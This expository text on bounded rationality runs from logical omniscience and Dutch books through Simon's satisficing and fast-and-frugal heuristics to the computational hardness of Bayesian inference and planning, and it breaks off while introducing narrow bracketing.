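# Reasoning and Deciding with Limited Computation

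## What an ideal reasoner is assumed to do, and what limited computation rules out

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, memory and processing power reason and decide, and how they should. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and early artificial intelligence, introduced the term in 1957, and it now covers work in those fields and in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, this work shares a departure from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given one's information, without using time or other resources to work it out.

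Suppose someone is offered two options. Option A pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi is 1, and nothing otherwise. Option B pays 0.6 for certain. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use this bet to show a limit of the standard theory of choice. The theory recommends only computing the digit, then taking A if it is 1 and B if it is 0.

Nobody can follow that advice. *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of π is 0!* (Sze, 2010) describes a record computation that used a formula to find the wanted digit without computing the earlier ones. It still took a cluster of 1,000 machines 23 days and used 503 years of processor time. The work grows roughly in proportion to the digit's position, and position 10¹⁰⁰ is 5 × 10⁸⁴ times further out. At Sze's rate, computing the digit for the bet would take more than 10⁸⁷ years of processor time.

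Most people would choose B. If the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, A is worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from B. Oesterheld and his co-authors also think B is the rational choice, but the standard theory does not allow for the reasoning behind it.

### The ideal agent

The theory describes an agent by its credences and its utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences must satisfy the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

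When evidence arrives, the agent assigns zero probability to every possibility the evidence rules out and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. For example, a detective might have credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the guilt of three suspects. If the detective then learns that the third was abroad, the credences for the other two become 0.625 and 0.375. The agent then chooses by expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which was 0.5 for option A.

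The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is based on bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent who has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which adds up to more than 1. Based on those credences, the agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100 whether or not the claim is true.

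A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together guaranteeing a loss. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti concluded that credences are defective if they expose an agent to a Dutch book. Mathematicians later proved a converse, that credences that obey the axioms never expose an agent to a Dutch book, given suitable limits on which bets count.

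### Where logical omniscience comes in

The axiom about logical truths is harmless in simple problems. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that Bayesian methods were first used in cases such as estimating the bias of a coin, where anyone who understands the set-up can see what follows from what. But the axiom also applies to truths that are hard to recognise.

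The axioms also require an agent to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of the premise it follows from. If X implies Y, then Y can be true either with X or without it. These cases exclude each other, so the credence in Y equals the credence in X plus the credence in Y without X, which cannot be negative. The 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of pi follows from the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, so an agent certain of those must give credence 1 to the right digit and 0 to the wrong one. The credence of 0.5 that made B look sensible therefore violates the axioms. The assumption that an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it believes is called logical omniscience.

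Having credence 0.5 that the digit is 1 even exposes an agent to an odd sort of Dutch book. If the digit is in fact 1, the agent will sell, for 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 1, and will lose 0.5 in every possible case, because the digit is 1 in every possible case. But the buyer would have to know the digit to arrange this loss on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that a "sure loss" need not be one that anybody can foresee, and that if it did have to be foreseeable, an agent could give some credence to a necessary falsehood without being exposed to a sure loss. It is hard to see why a loss that neither party can identify should count against the agent's reasoning.

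Ordinary judgment supports the agent here. In Pettigrew's example, a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw up truth tables has to find out whether (((p → q) → p) → p) is a logical truth. It is, and a four-row truth table proves it. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each row comes out true. That seems exactly right, but by the axioms the student should have been certain before starting the table.

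### Missing information and missing computation

A bettor can assign credence 0.5 both to a coin under a cup being heads and to a remote digit of pi being even. The bettor can't learn how the coin landed by thinking and has to lift the cup. For the digit, the bettor already has all the relevant information and lacks only the means to work out the answer. Probability theory handles the coin well because credences between 0 and 1 represent missing information, but it has no way to represent missing computation.

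Chess is a purer case, because both players see the whole board and know all the rules. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. In the textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz concludes that two ideal agents who cared only about winning would agree to a draw or see one of them resign before the first move. Real players have to play the game because they can't do the computation needed to work out the result in advance. Schwarz also imagines an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic everyone accepts, but hardly anyone would work it out in time to win the money.

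Schwarz observes that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which act to choose but doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. A fielder can catch a ball without solving for its trajectory, by running so as to keep the angle to it within a certain range. Habits and standing plans often work the same way. This is a fair reply to the complaint that a rational agent would be constantly calculating, but it doesn't help with the digit, because nobody knows a similar shortcut for it.

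A standard for judging choices still differs from advice on how to make them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality, the example is arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard for correct addition but a very poor way to teach it to children. Similarly, "Take A if the digit is 1" may well be the right rule for judging the choice afterwards, if the digit is ever known, but it doesn't help the person holding the ticket, who has to choose without knowing the digit.

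### Counting steps

To say precisely what is out of reach, one needs a measure of computation. Computer scientists count the steps a method takes and the memory it occupies, and they ask how both grow with the size of the problem. The great divide is between polynomial growth, where the number of steps rises like a fixed power of the size, and exponential growth, where each unit of size multiplies the steps. Truth tables grow exponentially, since every additional letter doubles the number of rows. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

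| Size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 (a millionth of a second) | 1,024 (a millionth of a second) |
| 50 | 125,000 (about a ten-thousandth of a second) | about 10¹⁵ (13 days) |
| 100 | 1,000,000 (a thousandth of a second) | about 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) |

A faster machine barely changes the right-hand column, because one that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more letters in the same time.

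The work of finding a digit of pi grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even though the number of steps grows only in proportion to the digit's position. The size of a problem is the length of its statement, and the number 10¹⁰⁰ takes just 101 digits to write down. Each digit added to the position multiplies the work by about ten. Sze recorded 12 days of processor time for bits near the hundred-billionth position, 121 days near the trillionth, 4 years near the ten-trillionth and 37 to 40 years near the hundred-trillionth. The memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the position, so an ordinary computer could hold the workings for the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit, but it would never finish the computation.

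Many planning problems are intractable, meaning that no known method for solving them stays fast as instances grow. For example, a salesman may have to visit a list of cities and return home within a fixed mileage. Checking a proposed route is quick, since one only adds up the distances, but finding a route is hard. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions one can check quickly. A fast general method for it would give fast methods for all of those problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Spotting a Dutch book is also NP-hard in general. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* sketches why. One can price a set of bets so that the seller is certain to lose exactly when a given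 formula is true in every row of its truth table.

The case for option B also needs the digit to be unpredictable, in the sense captured by pseudorandomness. A sequence is pseudorandom relative to a given computational limit if a rule fixes every term but no method within that limit predicts the terms better than chance. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that a single server computed the first 314 trillion decimal digits of pi in nearly 110 days. Anyone with access to the resulting files can look those digits up, but they may be as good as random to a person working with a pencil.

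Nobody has proved that the remote digits of pi are pseudorandom, or even that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits turns up in the long run as often as it would by chance. The evidence suggests that both are true. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) turned the 314 trillion digits into the coordinates of about 22 trillion points in a square and measured what fraction fell inside a quarter circle. If the points were random, four times that fraction should be close to pi. They got 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035, so the difference from pi is well within ordinary sampling error.

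Normality would not settle the bet anyway, because the digits of a normal number can be easy to compute. The number 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the whole numbers in order, is normal in base ten, and a little arithmetic gives its trillionth digit. The bettor needs the stronger assumption that no feasible method beats guessing. Oesterheld and colleagues say they know of no result on whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps, so the credence of 0.5 rests on a conjecture. The conjecture is reasonable to bet on, but anyone proposing a theory of limited reasoning has to acknowledge that it often starts from such assumptions.

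### Savage's question

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised this difficulty against his own theory in 1967, also using a remote digit of pi. He wrote that to comply with the theory, a person who had to risk money on the digit would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In the bet between A and B, if 0 and 1 are equally likely, someone who could look up the digit for free would collect 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average. Taking B without looking pays 0.6, so knowing the digit is worth 0.2, and any computation that costs more than that isn't worth doing.

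Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowances within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would "entail paradox". He was inclined to think it would, but admitted that he could not demonstrate it.

To judge whether a calculation is worth the time and effort, an agent has to estimate how likely the result is to change its choice. For that it needs credences strictly between 0 and 1 in the possible results, which the axioms forbid. An agent that obeys the axioms already has the answer, so the theory doesn't cover any agent that could gain by calculating. Deciding whether to calculate is also a calculation, which itself takes time and effort.

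Theorists have since differed in what they evaluate. Some evaluate a single choice and the beliefs behind it. Simon had already proposed that an agent take an option once it is good enough, and the philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage by letting an agent count as possible whatever it has not yet ruled out, which makes 0.5 a legitimate credence in the digit. Other theorists evaluate a course of thinking, and ask whether another hour of calculation is worthwhile. Still others evaluate a machine's program by how well it does across all the problems the machine is likely to face, so one missed digit matters very little.

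Oesterheld and colleagues think there can be no general theory of how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or of what odds to accept today on an unproved conjecture. They require only that an agent learn over a long record of bets. If remote binary digits of pi are pseudorandom in the relevant sense, an agent that keeps betting on them must eventually treat 0 and 1 as equally likely, but it need not do so at the start.

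## Satisficing: stopping at an option that is good enough

Someone selling a house usually hears from buyers one at a time and has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Simon used this example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he replaced the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser with the information and computing power of a real organism. His seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. He soon named this method satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset level of acceptability and then taking it. The preset level is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

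A rule that treats both $16,000 and $25,000 as "satisfactory" ignores the seller's preference for the higher price, but Simon pointed out that the seller may never have both offers at once. The rule also saves a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, which left fewer than 100 sequences to examine.

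Satisficing also works when options differ in several ways. Someone who cares about salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much of one they would give up for more of another, as they would need to do to find the best job.

A chooser will never find an acceptable option if its aspiration level is too high, and will accept almost anything if the level is too low. Simon therefore proposed that the level change with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. A more persistent chooser might respond to failure by looking for new options before lowering its aspiration level.

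In a 1956 sequel, Simon shifted his focus from the chooser to its environment and asked how simple a method of choice could be and still produce the adaptive behaviour that organisms show. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality. He notes that Simon saw a similarity between his own account and the simple robots of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter.

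### Judging the choice and judging the process

Twenty years later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon argued that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. In the bet on the remote digit of pi, a person who takes the certain 0.6 has deliberated well, even if the digit is 1 and the other option would have paid more.

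Simon's example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. An economist who knows the prices and nutritional contents of the foods can specify the right diet without knowing how the eater thinks. Someone who studies procedure wants to know how to find that diet and how much computation it takes. There is a good method for finding the diet but not for solving the travelling salesman's problem, so a theory of rationality for the salesman has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good routes.

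The two standards can also lead to different judgments in simple tasks. Simon describes experiments in which people saw a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of them X, and earned a reward for each correct prediction. Always guessing X is right 70% of the time. Almost everyone looked for a pattern instead and guessed X about as often as it appeared, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their guesses were substantively worse than they could have been, but their procedure was less clearly bad, since looking for patterns makes sense for someone who doesn't know the sequence is random.

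Satisficing can involve optimizing a simplified model. Simon and three colleagues worked out a rule for setting a factory's production level by assuming that every cost followed a quadratic formula. This made the best plan easy to compute, and the only forecasts it needed were average values. Real costs don't follow the formula exactly, so the plan was optimal only within the model, but Simon and his colleagues hoped it would work well in the factory. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described this as finding the optimum for a simplified world. The alternative is to find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and he thought neither approach was better in general.

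### What it takes to set the best threshold

Suppose that offers for the house are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each offer costs the seller c to obtain, and that the seller takes the first offer of at least t. Each offer then has a probability of 1 − t of qualifying, so the search takes 1/(1 − t) offers on average. The accepted offer lies somewhere between t and 1 and averages (1 + t)/2. The average net return is therefore

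(1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t).

Raising t increases the average accepted offer at a rate of 1/2 and the average cost of searching at a rate of c/(1 − t)². The best threshold makes these rates equal, so (1 − t)² = 2c and t = 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the best threshold is 0.8. On average, the seller then goes through five offers, spends 0.1 on searching, accepts an offer of 0.9 and nets 0.8.

The net return equals the threshold because a seller with an offer of exactly 0.8 should be indifferent between accepting it and continuing to search. One more offer has a 0.2 chance of being better, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain is 0.02, which equals the cost of getting that offer.

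In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon derived the same rule for a seller who has a deadline and pays nothing for offers. Each day, the lowest price the seller should accept is the expected value of waiting for later offers. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller can work backwards from the last day, when any offer is acceptable and the average offer is 0.5. On the second day the seller should therefore accept 0.5 or more. This gives an expected value of 0.625 before the second day's offer arrives, so on the first day the seller should accept 0.625 or more.

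All of this is easy for someone who knows how the offers are distributed and what they cost. Simon pointed out that a seller can use an acceptance price without this knowledge, but needs "virtually complete information" about later offers to work out the best price. If the highest possible offer is 0.7, a seller who holds out for 0.8 will never sell.

With the distribution as first described and c at 0.02, different thresholds give these results:

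| Threshold | Offers needed, on average | Accepted offer, on average | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A rough threshold does nearly as well as the best one, unless it is far too high. Simon suggested that a seller who lacks the information start high, watch the offers and adjust the price gradually. A seller who starts at 0.95 and comes down by 0.05 after every refusal nets 0.76 on average. If the highest possible offer is only 0.7, the same seller nets about 0.38, compared with a best possible result of 0.53, while the seller with a fixed threshold of 0.8 never sells and keeps paying for offers. A seller who adjusts the price still needs some idea of the market, because one who started at 100 and came down in steps of 0.05 would refuse almost two thousand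 offers before accepting one.

### Is it optimizing with search costs added?

In the economist George Stigler's 1961 analysis of the search for a used car, the buyer keeps looking until the expected gain from another look no longer covers its cost. Many economists concluded that satisficing is just maximizing with the cost of search included. On this view, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality, "boundedly rational agents are utility maximizers after all", once the constraints are clear. The agent doesn't have to do the calculation, since Milton Friedman had argued that economists may model people as if they maximized, however they actually decide.

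Simon knew that satisficing can be equivalent to optimizing when the cost of search is included, and in his Nobel lecture he credited his 1956 paper with proving this for the sale of a house. But he argued that the agent usually lacks the numbers for this calculation. To weigh the cost of further search against its return, the agent has to estimate both, in a situation that was already too complicated to optimize.

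Herbert Simon first noticed the problem in 1934–5, while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. Two departments kept disagreeing over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure that. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

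A weakness of the "as if" defence is that an economist can use it to describe any seller with a fixed threshold as an optimizer. In the worked example, a threshold t is optimal when the search cost is (1 − t)²/2, so a seller who always takes the first offer above 0.6 is behaving optimally if each offer costs 0.08. The description is informative only if the economist has a separate measure of the search cost, rather than inferring it from the seller's behaviour.

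Simon conceded that, in the long run, choice with adjustable aspiration levels might turn out to be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. In 1955 he had also written that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both, and the table of thresholds is such a standard. The economists' calculation is a good way to judge a seller's rule from outside if the judge knows the distribution and the costs, but it is poor advice for a seller who doesn't know them. I. J. Good's Type II rationality, which maximizes expected utility with the cost of deliberation included, requires the same kind of estimates.

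### When ignoring information predicts better

In the house sale, a simple rule saves effort but gives up a little quality. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues go further and claim that a rule that ignores some information can predict better than one that uses all of it, even if gathering information and computing take no time or effort. Whether it does depends on the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to birds: where many insects are on plants and few are flying, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air. A rule is ecologically rational if it suits the structure of its environment.

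Gigerenzer's group calls such rules fast-and-frugal heuristics. One of them, Take The Best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. The person guessing ranks cues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a university, by how often each has pointed to the right answer. They go down the list to the first cue on which the cities differ, pick the city it favours and ignore the rest. Someone using another of these heuristics, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and gives them all equal weight.

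Statisticians explain the advantage by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction across all possible samples and the true average. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the scatter in the outcomes, which no method can remove.

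Suppose the noon temperature in a town averages 20 degrees in May, with a day-to-day variance of 36. One forecaster predicts the average of readings from four separate days. This prediction has no bias and a variance of 36/4 = 9. Adding the squared bias, the variance of the prediction and the day-to-day variance gives an expected squared error of 0 + 9 + 36 = 45. Another forecaster ignores the readings and always predicts 18. That prediction has a bias of 2 degrees and no variance, so its expected squared error is 4 + 0 + 36 = 40. Ignoring the data gives the lower error when there are fewer than nine readings, and the two methods tie at nine. With sixteen readings, averaging has the lower error, at 38.25.

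Multiple regression, which fits a separate weight to every cue, resembles the average of four readings. It can represent many patterns, but a small sample can make its weights very inaccurate. Tallying is closer to the fixed guess because its weights don't depend on the sample.

The standard evidence is a 1999 comparison by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites as a case of tallying beating regression on small samples. They used twenty real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the items in a data set, then predicted which of two items from the other half scored higher.

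| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Of the three, regression fit the original data best but predicted new data worst. The margins are small, though, and there are stronger alternatives to ordinary regression. Statisticians can also reduce variance by shrinking the weights towards zero, which uses every cue but limits how much a small sample can change the weights. The comparison therefore supports simple rules over methods that fit a small sample too closely. It isn't evidence against an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who would start with sensible credences about the weights and wouldn't overreact to a few cases.

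### How an agent picks its rule

The forecaster who always predicted 18 did well because 18 was close to the truth. A fixed guess of 10 would have produced an error of 136. Critics of ecological rationality similarly argue that showing a heuristic succeeds in an environment the researcher has chosen doesn't explain how an agent could have known to use it there.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes's work on simple linear rules illustrates the difficulty. One of his rules subtracted how often a couple fought from how often they made love to predict whether they would rate their marriage as happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the difference was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and for only 2 of the 30 happy ones, so the rule classified 40 of the 42 couples correctly. But somebody had to know which two things to count and which one to subtract. Dawes stressed that choosing the variables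 takes human judgment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2016), reports that no simple rule of this kind predicts well on all the common benchmark data sets, though for almost every data set some simple rule does. A researcher can try every rule and then pick the best, but an agent has to choose a rule before it sees the results. If it uses a small sample to choose among many rules, its choice will vary with the sample, which reintroduces some of the variance that simple rules avoid.

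People adapt their rules to their surroundings. Gigerenzer and Florian Artinger studied 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% relied on some form of satisficing. Most started with a price in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut it by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut their prices sooner, waiting about 3% less time for each additional competitor. This is good evidence that dealers adjust the waiting time sensibly, but it doesn't show how they came to use this kind of rule. In the theory of bounded optimality, the goal is to find the best program a given machine can run, and the choice of rules is part of that program.

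## How hard ideal belief and choice are to compute

An ideal reasoner has a credence for every combination of true and false among the claims it considers. For 30 claims, there are 2³⁰ combinations. Their credences add up to 1, so specifying them all takes 1,073,741,823 (2³⁰ − 1) numbers.

Far fewer numbers are enough if most of the claims don't bear directly on each other. Suppose the claims are that it rains on day 1, that it rains on day 2, and so on up to day 30, and that each day's weather depends only on the weather the day before. The first day needs one number, the chance of rain. Each of the other 29 days needs two, the chance of rain if the day before was wet and the chance if it was dry, for a total of 59.

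This chain is a simple Bayesian network, in which arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on, and never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a particular combination of values for all the variables. If every variable is yes-or-no, one with three parents needs eight numbers, so a network of 30 variables with at most three parents each needs at most 240 numbers in total.

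The chain is also easy to compute with. If the chance of rain is 0.5 on the first day, 0.7 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one, the chance on the second day is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. On the third day it is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.425. Getting to the last day takes 29 such steps, whereas adding up every possible history of the earlier days would take 536,870,912 terms. Other networks are just as short to write down but have no such shortcut.

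### A logic puzzle as a probability question

*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that computing exact probabilities in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic problem into a network, and *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) explains how to do this.

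Suppose a host is choosing guests from Ann, Bob and Cara under three rules. At least one of Ann and Bob must come, Bob and Cara can't both come, and Ann comes only if Cara does. Each guest becomes a variable with no parents and a 0.5 chance of coming. Each rule becomes a variable whose parents are the guests it mentions and whose table contains only 0s and 1s. For example, the rule about Bob and Cara has probability 0 of holding if both come and 1 otherwise. Further variables combine the rules two at a time, ending with a variable S that is true exactly when every rule holds.

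All eight guest lists are equally likely, and two of them satisfy the rules: Ann with Cara, and Bob alone. The probability of S is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. With n guests, the probability is the number of acceptable lists divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The network is not much larger than the puzzle, so a fast method for exact inference would give a fast way to decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. That problem is NP-hard, so exact inference is too. Like most results in this area, this one rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP (those whose solutions a computer can check quickly) have no fast method.

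### Why rough answers can be hard too

A host can estimate the probability of S by drawing guest lists at random and counting how many satisfy the rules. With 50,000 lists, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value at least 95% of the time, however many guests there are. But if there are 100 guests and only one acceptable list, the true probability is about 10⁻³⁰. An estimate of 0 is then off by only 10⁻³⁰, but the host still can't tell from it whether the puzzle has a solution. A method that guaranteed an answer within a fixed ratio of the true value would have to distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from 0, so it would solve the puzzle.

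Reasoners usually want a probability given some evidence, and even approximating it to within a fixed margin of error is hard. Kwisthout reports a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error below any fixed margin smaller than one half. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most one half, so no fast method can guarantee an improvement on a constant guess. The result holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable.

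The party example shows why. Suppose a fast method did guarantee an error below one half, and the host used it to estimate the probability that Ann comes, given that S is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above 0, so some acceptable list includes Ann. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 1, so some acceptable list leaves her out. The host includes or excludes Ann accordingly, adds that decision to the rules, and does the same for Bob and each remaining guest. If an acceptable list exists, this finds one after n estimates. If none exists, the final list breaks a rule, which the host can check quickly.

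### Planning when the state is hidden

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) compared how hard it is to find the best plan when the agent sees its state, when it sees nothing and when it gets only partial information.

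An agent that always sees its state can find the best plan in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step, as the house seller with a deadline did. An agent that sees nothing has to commit to a list of actions in advance. Computing how well a given list does on average is quick, but finding the best list is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

Partial information makes planning harder still, because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. A doctor who runs one yes-or-no test a day for 30 days could see any of about a billion sequences of results, and the best plan might call for a different treatment after each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They also showed that,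 even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent with polynomial time and memory for each decision most likely couldn't carry out an optimal plan.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, fast methods are unlikely to guarantee even a plan within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. The search can also be limited to plans that are short to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that problem in a lower class than PSPACE, but one that still contains all of NP.

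### The tractable cognition thesis

Human minds also have limited computing power. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses the proposal that tractability constrains human cognitive capacities, so psychologists should reject any theory on which the mind computes something intractable. Many psychologists take "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time, but van Rooij argues that this definition could exclude true theories.

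She prefers a standard called fixed-parameter tractability. A problem meets it if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though perhaps exponentially with some other quantity k. Suppose a method takes 2ᵏ × n steps on an input of size n. If n is 1,000 and k is 10, it takes about a million steps, which is easy. If k is 100, it takes about 10³³. A theory that relies on such a method is plausible only if k is small in the situations people face, and psychologists can investigate whether it is.

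The thesis creates a problem for Bayesian models of the mind. In many of these models, people infer the most probable explanation of what they observe, such as the combination of goals that best accounts for someone's actions. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that finding this explanation in a belief network is NP-hard even when the network's description grows linearly with the number of variables. Modellers usually reply that the mind approximates the calculation.

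Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that approximation alone doesn't make finding the most probable explanation tractable. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability reaches any fixed level between 0 and 1. They accept that modellers' approximate methods often run fast and give good results, but say these methods succeed on a restricted set of inputs, while the models are meant to cover many more.

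Despite this argument, minds could still approximate Bayesian reasoning well on the problems people actually meet, but anyone who claims they do needs to say what those problems have in common. Kwisthout and colleagues want modellers to build these shared features into their theories as restrictions, then prove that the restricted problem is tractable.

Another reply is that evolution has equipped people with good shortcuts, such as Gigerenzer's heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this moves the problem to evolution, which would have had to find the right shortcuts. This is a serious difficulty for claims that the mind's shortcuts are close to the best possible, but less so for claims that they are good enough to survive on.

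### Rare worst cases, helpful structure and small problems

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method that is slow on a few unusual inputs may still be fast on the rest. Camara (2023), in *Tractable Choice*, imagines a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the others. Someone who can't spare a year could stop it after a minute and, if it hasn't finished, accept a suboptimal option. This always takes about a minute and gives the best choice 99% of the time. Camara grants that this may be reasonable, but it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. People who object to worst-case analysis should therefore relax the definition of rationality rather than the definition of tractability.

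The share of hard cases depends on where the problems come from. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested a standard method on random logic puzzles whose rules each mentioned three variables. Puzzles with few or very many rules per variable were usually easy, while those with about 4.3 were much harder. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in almost every case. They multiply large random primes because they believe nobody can quickly factor the typical product.

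Structure can make large problems easy, as it did for the chain of rainy days. For exact inference, the relevant measure of structure is treewidth, which is 1 for a chain and rises as the connections in a network become more tangled. A square grid with k variables on each side has treewidth k. Exact inference with yes-or-no variables takes roughly n × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps, where n is the number of variables and w is the treewidth. A network of 1,000 variables takes about two million steps if its treewidth is 10, but more than 10³³ if its treewidth is 100.

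Low treewidth is more than a convenience. Kwisthout reports that it is necessary for fast exact inference, and that it is also sufficient if each variable has only a few possible values. Approximate methods depend on different conditions:

| Goal | In arbitrary networks | What makes it tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | NP-hard | Low treewidth and few values per variable |
| Probability of an event, within a fixed margin | Fast, by random sampling | Nothing further |
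| Probability of an event, within a fixed ratio | NP-hard | A probability that isn't too small |
| Probability given evidence, within a fixed margin | NP-hard | Evidence that isn't too improbable, or few pieces of evidence and no table entries near 0 or 1 |

The condition about improbable evidence arises because the simplest sampling method discards every sample that conflicts with the evidence. In the puzzle with three guests, the host keeps a quarter of the random lists. With 100 guests and one acceptable list, the host would have to draw about 10³⁰ lists to get it.

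Real problems may also be small. Hardness results describe how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, so they don't show that any particular problem is too hard to solve. Checking every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables takes 2³⁰ steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second finishes in about a second. But a person taking a thousand steps a second would need 12 days, and everyday knowledge involves far more than 30 variables. The reply that real problems are small therefore works for many laboratory tasks, but not for a theory meant to cover ordinary life as well.

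### Making many choices at once

A shopper choosing among hundreds of products, or an investor choosing among dozens of assets, can rarely examine every combination. Many people use narrow bracketing, which means making each decision without considering the others. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) tries to derive this habit from limits on computation.

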